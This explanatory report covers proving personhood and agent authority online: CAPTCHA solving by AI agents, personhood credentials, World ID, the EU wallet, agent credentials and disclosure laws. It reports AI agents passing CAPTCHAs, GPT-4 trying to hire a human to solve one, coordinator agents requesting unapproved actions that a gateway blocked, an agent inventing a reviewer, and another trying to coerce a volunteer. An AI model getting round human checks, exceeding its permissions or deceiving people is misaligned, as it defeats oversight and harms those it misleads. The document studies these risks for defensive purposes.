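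Most honest users face only a short delay, around three seconds per gesture plus the time spent holding it. Wrongly rejecting honest users is a much bigger problem. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a bank account and 100 of them are impostors with swapped faces. At the rates in this experiment, the system would stop about 97 impostors and turn away about 11,100 honest applicants. The bank would have to offer those applicants another way to prove who they are, perhaps a call with its staff, which the 97 impostors could also request.

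## Proving that an account belongs to a person, or an agent to its owner

A bank has to know who an applicant is, but a forum or ticket shop may only need to know that the applicant is a person who has not already signed up many times. For about two decades, websites have mostly tried to check this with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or dragging a piece into a jigsaw.

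### Puzzles that software can solve

As recently as May 2025, interactive puzzles still separated the two fairly well. People solved 93.3 percent of those in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every AI agent fell far short of that. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight agents ten kinds of CAPTCHA. For eight of the ten kinds they also ran a stricter version, which accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. These were the five strongest agents:

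| Agent | Ten kinds, answer only | Eight kinds, answer only | Eight kinds, answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Training a model specifically to solve CAPTCHAs also improves its results. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a model trained this way solved 84.2 percent of a different set of puzzles, compared with 56.8 percent for GPT-5.4. A correct answer is therefore no longer good evidence that the user is a person.

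The last column of the table looks more hopeful for websites. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports a similar gap between people and agents. Both picked out the right pictures equally well, but the order of their clicks reliably distinguished them. A site that tracks how visitors solve a puzzle can still detect many of today's agents.

But an attacker can keep trying. An agent that passes 45 percent of the time needs about 2.2 attempts per account, and one that passes 23.8 percent of the time needs about 4.2, a difference that hardly matters to somebody making thousands of accounts. Agents may also learn to click the way people do. A program that gets stuck can send the puzzle to a human solver for a fraction of a cent, much as GPT-4 tried to do through TaskRabbit in 2023. CAPTCHAs therefore do little against an attacker who has a good model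 or a little money to pay solvers. They still keep out crude programs, and the three weakest agents in Song and colleagues' test had average pass rates between 9.4 and 20.2 percent.

### A credential that reveals only that its holder is a person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose to base personhood credentials on two things that AI cannot do, which are to turn up somewhere in the flesh and to break strong cryptography. They don't commit themselves to a particular design, but a common one works like this for a woman called Nadia:

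1. Nadia applies to an issuer, perhaps her tax office. It checks that she is a real person and that it has not already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer signs the secret in a sealed form, so it can certify *s* without seeing it.
3. When Nadia joins a forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym, *P* = *F*(*s*, name of the forum). *F* is a one-way function, which means that nobody can work back from *P* to *s*.
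4. The phone sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that *P* comes from the forum's name and from some secret that the issuer has signed.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for *P* among its existing accounts. If *P* is already there, Nadia has signed up before.

Nadia's secret, *s*, always gives the same pseudonym on the same forum, so she cannot pose as two people there. A dating site has a different name, so she gets an unrelated pseudonym on it, and the two sites cannot tell that they share a user. The issuer must never learn *s*, because it could then calculate her pseudonym for every site and find her accounts. Adler and colleagues require that her pseudonyms remain unlinkable even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

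A site could instead allow each person, say, three accounts by adding a counter, *P* = *F*(*s*, name of the forum, *i*), and accepting only 1, 2 or 3 for *i*. The three accounts would look unrelated, but the person couldn't open a fourth. The site can also enforce bans, because a banned user who comes back will produce the same pseudonym.

Douceur proved that nobody can count the members of a network that has no trusted authority. This scheme adds an authority and tries to keep it from learning anything. An attacker is then limited by how many people he can enlist, not how many computers he can rent. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that no single institution decides who counts as human. This loosens the limit on attackers. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, 2,000 recruits could give an attacker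 10,000 accounts.

### Rented, stolen and forced credentials

The proof shows that somebody's credential was used to open an account, not who is using the account now. A site that treats it as proof of the current user makes the same mistake Ben made about Maria's mailbox. Nadia could open an account and then sell it or hand it to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts all day and pass them to bots.

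How much a market in rented credentials matters depends on how many personas an operator needs. If a rented credential cost $20, a swarm of 5,000 personas would cost $100,000, which would put off many operators. The campaign around XZ Utils needed about four names, which would have cost $80, so a personhood credential would barely have inconvenienced whoever was behind it. The same is true of a fraudster who needs only one convincing profile on a dating site, though he could no longer run hundreds of them at once.

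Limits per service give owners some reason not to rent out their credentials, because Nadia would use up her own place on the forum, but they won't deter someone who has no interest in the forum. Issuers can also make credentials expire and check holders again, which limits how long a rented one works but sends every honest holder back to the tax office.

Cancelling a stolen credential puts security in conflict with privacy, because the issuer needs a record connecting the credential to Nadia, and the scheme is designed to avoid keeping such records. Short expiry dates reduce the problem because a stolen credential soon stops working even if nobody cancels it.

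Scam compounds in Southeast Asia already force trafficked workers to type messages, and could force them to enrol for credentials too. A repressive government could refuse credentials to its critics, or block the equipment needed to get them, and then dismiss the critics' unverified posts as the work of bots.

A corrupt issuer is harder to catch than a corrupt holder. It could sign thousands of secrets for people who don't exist, and the proofs would hide the fraud because sites can't see which credential an account uses. Outside auditors could compare the number of credentials with the number of eligible people. That would expose an issuer that had certified six million adults in a country of five million, but not one that had added 10,000 fake people. Sites could stop accepting a suspect issuer's credentials, but then its honest holders would lose their accounts too.

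Some people cannot enrol. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion lack a digital identity usable for online transactions. Refugees may have the most trouble enrolling. Adler and colleagues suggest making the credential optional and using it only for extra features.

An optional credential may become effectively required once most people have it. If nine in ten real users of a forum verified themselves and no fake accounts did, the odds that an unverified account was fake would rise tenfold, as with a missing content credential. Adler and colleagues rely on this effect to expose untrustworthy AI agents, whose owners would have a reason not to verify them. It would also count against a refugee without papers, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might discount people who choose not to verify.

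### The case for anonymity

The strongest objection to personhood credentials comes from people who need to speak without being identified. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", and Donath's Usenet users hid their names because of illnesses and disapproving employers. Such people need to be anonymous and to believe that they are. Someone who has just shown a passport at a government office may not trust a mathematical argument that the government can't read her posts.

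Even when a credential keeps Nadia's accounts cryptographically unlinkable, her posts can still identify her. A site that allows one account per person prevents throwaway accounts, so everything she writes there collects under one pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues matched people from this kind of material, and matching was easier when someone had revealed more. Letting each person have several unlinked accounts would help, but deceivers could then have several too.

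Proponents reply that the internet will change even without personhood credentials. If sites can't tell people from software, they will probably ask for identity cards and selfies, which reveal far more than the sites need and which AI can increasingly fake. Some governments may go further. Adler and colleagues mention a Chinese proposal for a national system tying online activity to legal identities.

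This argument works well for sites that would otherwise demand a passport, but less well for sites that ask for nothing today and might start asking. Once most people carry a credential, a site can request it with almost no effort, so total checking could rise even though each check reveals less. Whether the additional checks would outweigh the privacy gained in each one depends on how sites behave, and nobody has run such a system widely enough to find out.

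### World ID and the European wallet in late 2026

The largest attempt is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. An orb-shaped device photographs a person's irises to check that she hasn't enrolled before, and an app on her phone then supplies cryptographic proofs that she is a unique human. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports World's claim that more than 18 million people hold a World ID, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide. World had already claimed nearly 18 million in March, so growth since then seems to have been slow, though both figures are rounded and self-reported.

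In October 2026, World began offering its tools to banks. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* lists investment and technology firms among the first partners, but no bank. One tool puts a badge on verified participants in a Zoom call. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* reports that the tool is meant to confirm that the person on the call is the one who enrolled for that account.

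World uses the Arup fraud to promote the badge, but fraudsters are unique humans too and could enrol with their own irises. Proof that a human was present would not have shown the employee in Hong Kong whether that human was the chief financial officer. The company would also have had to know in advance which account belonged to the officer and refuse instructions from any other.

Another difficulty with World as an issuer is its associated cryptocurrency token, which gives World and its users financial interests that a tax office wouldn't have. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, and some have since lifted their restrictions.

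The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can disclose one fact at a time, for example that its owner is over 18, without her name or date of birth. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies to accept them a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Using a wallet is voluntary.

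Most countries will miss the first deadline. In October, three of the 27 (Italy, Greece and Denmark) said they were ready to launch, six had a test version, 17 were still working on it and Bulgaria admitted that it would be late, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026). By 2 December, a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) was saying that practically no country would be on time. Biometric Update's *Finland, Bulgaria establish oversight for EUDI Wallet, but differ in practical readiness* also puts the launch of Finland's wallet in 2027.

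Part of the delay comes from the European Commission, which kept changing the technical framework and was still working on certification requirements in December. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that the Commission listed no national wallet as certified and quotes an industry executive who thinks the formal requirements may not all be met until late 2027. Demand is also uncertain, because people have little reason to install a wallet that few services accept, and low adoption gives services little reason to accept it.

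The wallet could become a basis for personhood credentials, but it serves a different purpose. A forum that receives proof that a visitor is over 18 still can't tell whether she already has an account there. Two sites could also match her without knowing her name if her wallet showed both of them the same signature. The EU's rules restrict what wallet providers may collect and combine, whereas Adler and colleagues want tracking to be impossible even for an issuer that breaks the rules.

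### What an agent should be able to prove

When Nadia's AI agent tries to buy something for her, it doesn't help the shop to ask whether the buyer is human. The shop needs to know whose agent it is and what she has allowed it to do. An agent credential should therefore state at least three things:

- **Owner:** the person or organisation that answers for the agent, by name or by a pseudonym that a court or a platform could act on.
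- **Task:** what the owner sent it to do, such as ordering packaging for one warehouse.
- **Permissions:** what it may do on the way, such as spending up to $5,000 with three listed suppliers before Friday, but not changing anybody's bank details.

The owner signs statements that link the agent to them, and the agent presents these as a credential. The credential also needs an end date and a way to cancel it. The other party has to check that the agent holds the key that matches the credential, because otherwise a second agent could copy the credential and use it.

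A personhood credential can cover part of the first item. It could show that a real person is behind the agent, and a site could suspend that person's agents if one of them caused trouble. It could also show that 40 agents bidding in an auction all belong to one person, without naming her. World ID for Agents similarly lets a person pass her proofs to an agent, which shows them to other services. But such a proof doesn't by itself show what she allowed the agent to do. Adler and colleagues also point out that a victim has nobody to sue, because the owner remains anonymous.

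Existing standards provide some of what is still needed. OAuth, which many websites use, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. W3C's Verifiable Credentials standard defines a format for signed statements, such as a driving licence or a degree, that a computer can check. Both predate AI agents, and OAuth permissions are often as broad as "read and send mail", which would let a scheduling agent send Ben a false invoice. Adler and colleagues thought in 2024 that a fuller framework for verifying agents and their owners would probably be needed.

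### When agents deceive other agents

The holder of a genuine credential can still make false claims. This matters more as agents start to rely on one another's reports, because an attacker can then target the software with a deception that honest agents pass on. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested this with 12 cooperating agents that prepared short briefs about an event or the supply of an item. Some agents did research, some verified it, some published reports, and three coordinators made the final decisions. Official records, kept outside the agents' reach, determined which facts were supported and which actions were approved.

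One experiment tested whether a false claim gains credibility when several publishers repeat it. A coordinator saw three reports that all relied on the same unsupported source. In one version a single publisher issued all three reports, and in the other they came from different publishers. Every publisher was genuine, and the coordinator could see where the claim came from.

The coordinators wrongly marked the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases (78.3 percent) with several publishers and in 45 of 60 (75.0 percent) with one. A difference of two cases is no evidence that the extra publishers mattered, or that the agents resisted social pressure. In the event briefs, they accepted the false claim every time with either one publisher or several, so the extra publishers could not have raised the error rate.

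Boots then tried correcting the false claim, but withdrawing it at its source left many copies in use. When the notice named only the original source, 52 of 360 later decisions (14.4 percent) were still wrong. When it also listed the reports that had relied on that source, 29 were still wrong (8.1 percent). Both notices went to the same agents, but the longer one may have helped simply because it was more detailed.

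Correcting the facts did not stop coordinators from requesting unapproved actions. In every version of the correction test that began with a misleading claim, all 90 coordinator decisions included such a request. Reminding the agents to check their permissions made no difference. In a related test, coordinators returned a properly supported decision and requested an unapproved action in the same answer. Even with honest material, only 38 of 70 trial runs met the full standard for a safe result, so deception can't explain all the unapproved requests.

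None of the requests went through, because a gateway outside the agents compared each one with the official list of approvals and blocked it. Boots had built the gateway to do that, so its perfect score doesn't measure how well such a gateway would withstand an attack. It would also have let through a harmful action that somebody had approved by mistake. Still, it has a clear advantage over the reminders because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The Singapore rule requiring ink on a payment slip worked the same way, even though the person it applied to had already believed the impostors.

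An agent that receives a report therefore needs to check three things separately: who sent it, using a valid credential; whether the claim has support, using the underlying records; and whether the agent has permission to act from someone entitled to give it. In Boots's tests, the identities were all valid, but the claims lacked support and the agents lacked permission to act.

The experiments used one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two made-up tasks with a fixed schedule. A larger model would probably check claims more carefully and might request fewer unapproved actions. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about agents in general.

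### Laws on disclosure and impersonation

Several laws now require software to identify itself as software. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments passed that year delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept this date, though they gave makers of existing generators a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

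California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids people from using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive that person into a purchase or influence a vote. They can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The law may not cover a bot that befriends someone to obtain a password, since the bot is selling nothing.

Since April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule has forbidden posing as a business or government agency in commerce, whether the impersonator is a person or software. The rule also makes it easier for the commission to seek penalties and refunds in court. In the same year, the commission proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. A caller who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents is already committing fraud under older laws.

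The main weakness of all these disclosure rules is that they won't stop a fraudster who is already willing to risk prison for theft, since the penalty for not disclosing a chatbot is smaller. He can run an open-weight model on his own machines, remove any disclosure its makers trained into it, and work from a country that won't extradite him. Investigators have to find him before any penalty applies, and disclosure laws don't help much with that. Adler and colleagues note that the American bot bills they reviewed would require a bot to disclose that it is a bot, but not who runs it.

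These laws also fit badly when agents deceive people on their own initiative. California's law depends on someone's intent to mislead, and AISI's staff did not intend to mislead a maintainer on GitHub when Mythos 5 invented a reviewer. The European duty suits such cases better because it covers the provider's design, regardless of intent, but it requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was a program and still tried to coerce a volunteer. In the research on political arguments, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

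The laws are most useful against companies with an address and a reputation, which might otherwise let customers think a sales bot was a person. As those companies comply, people will get used to seeing the label. They may then assume that an unlabeled message comes from a human, which would help fraudsters who use unlabeled bots.
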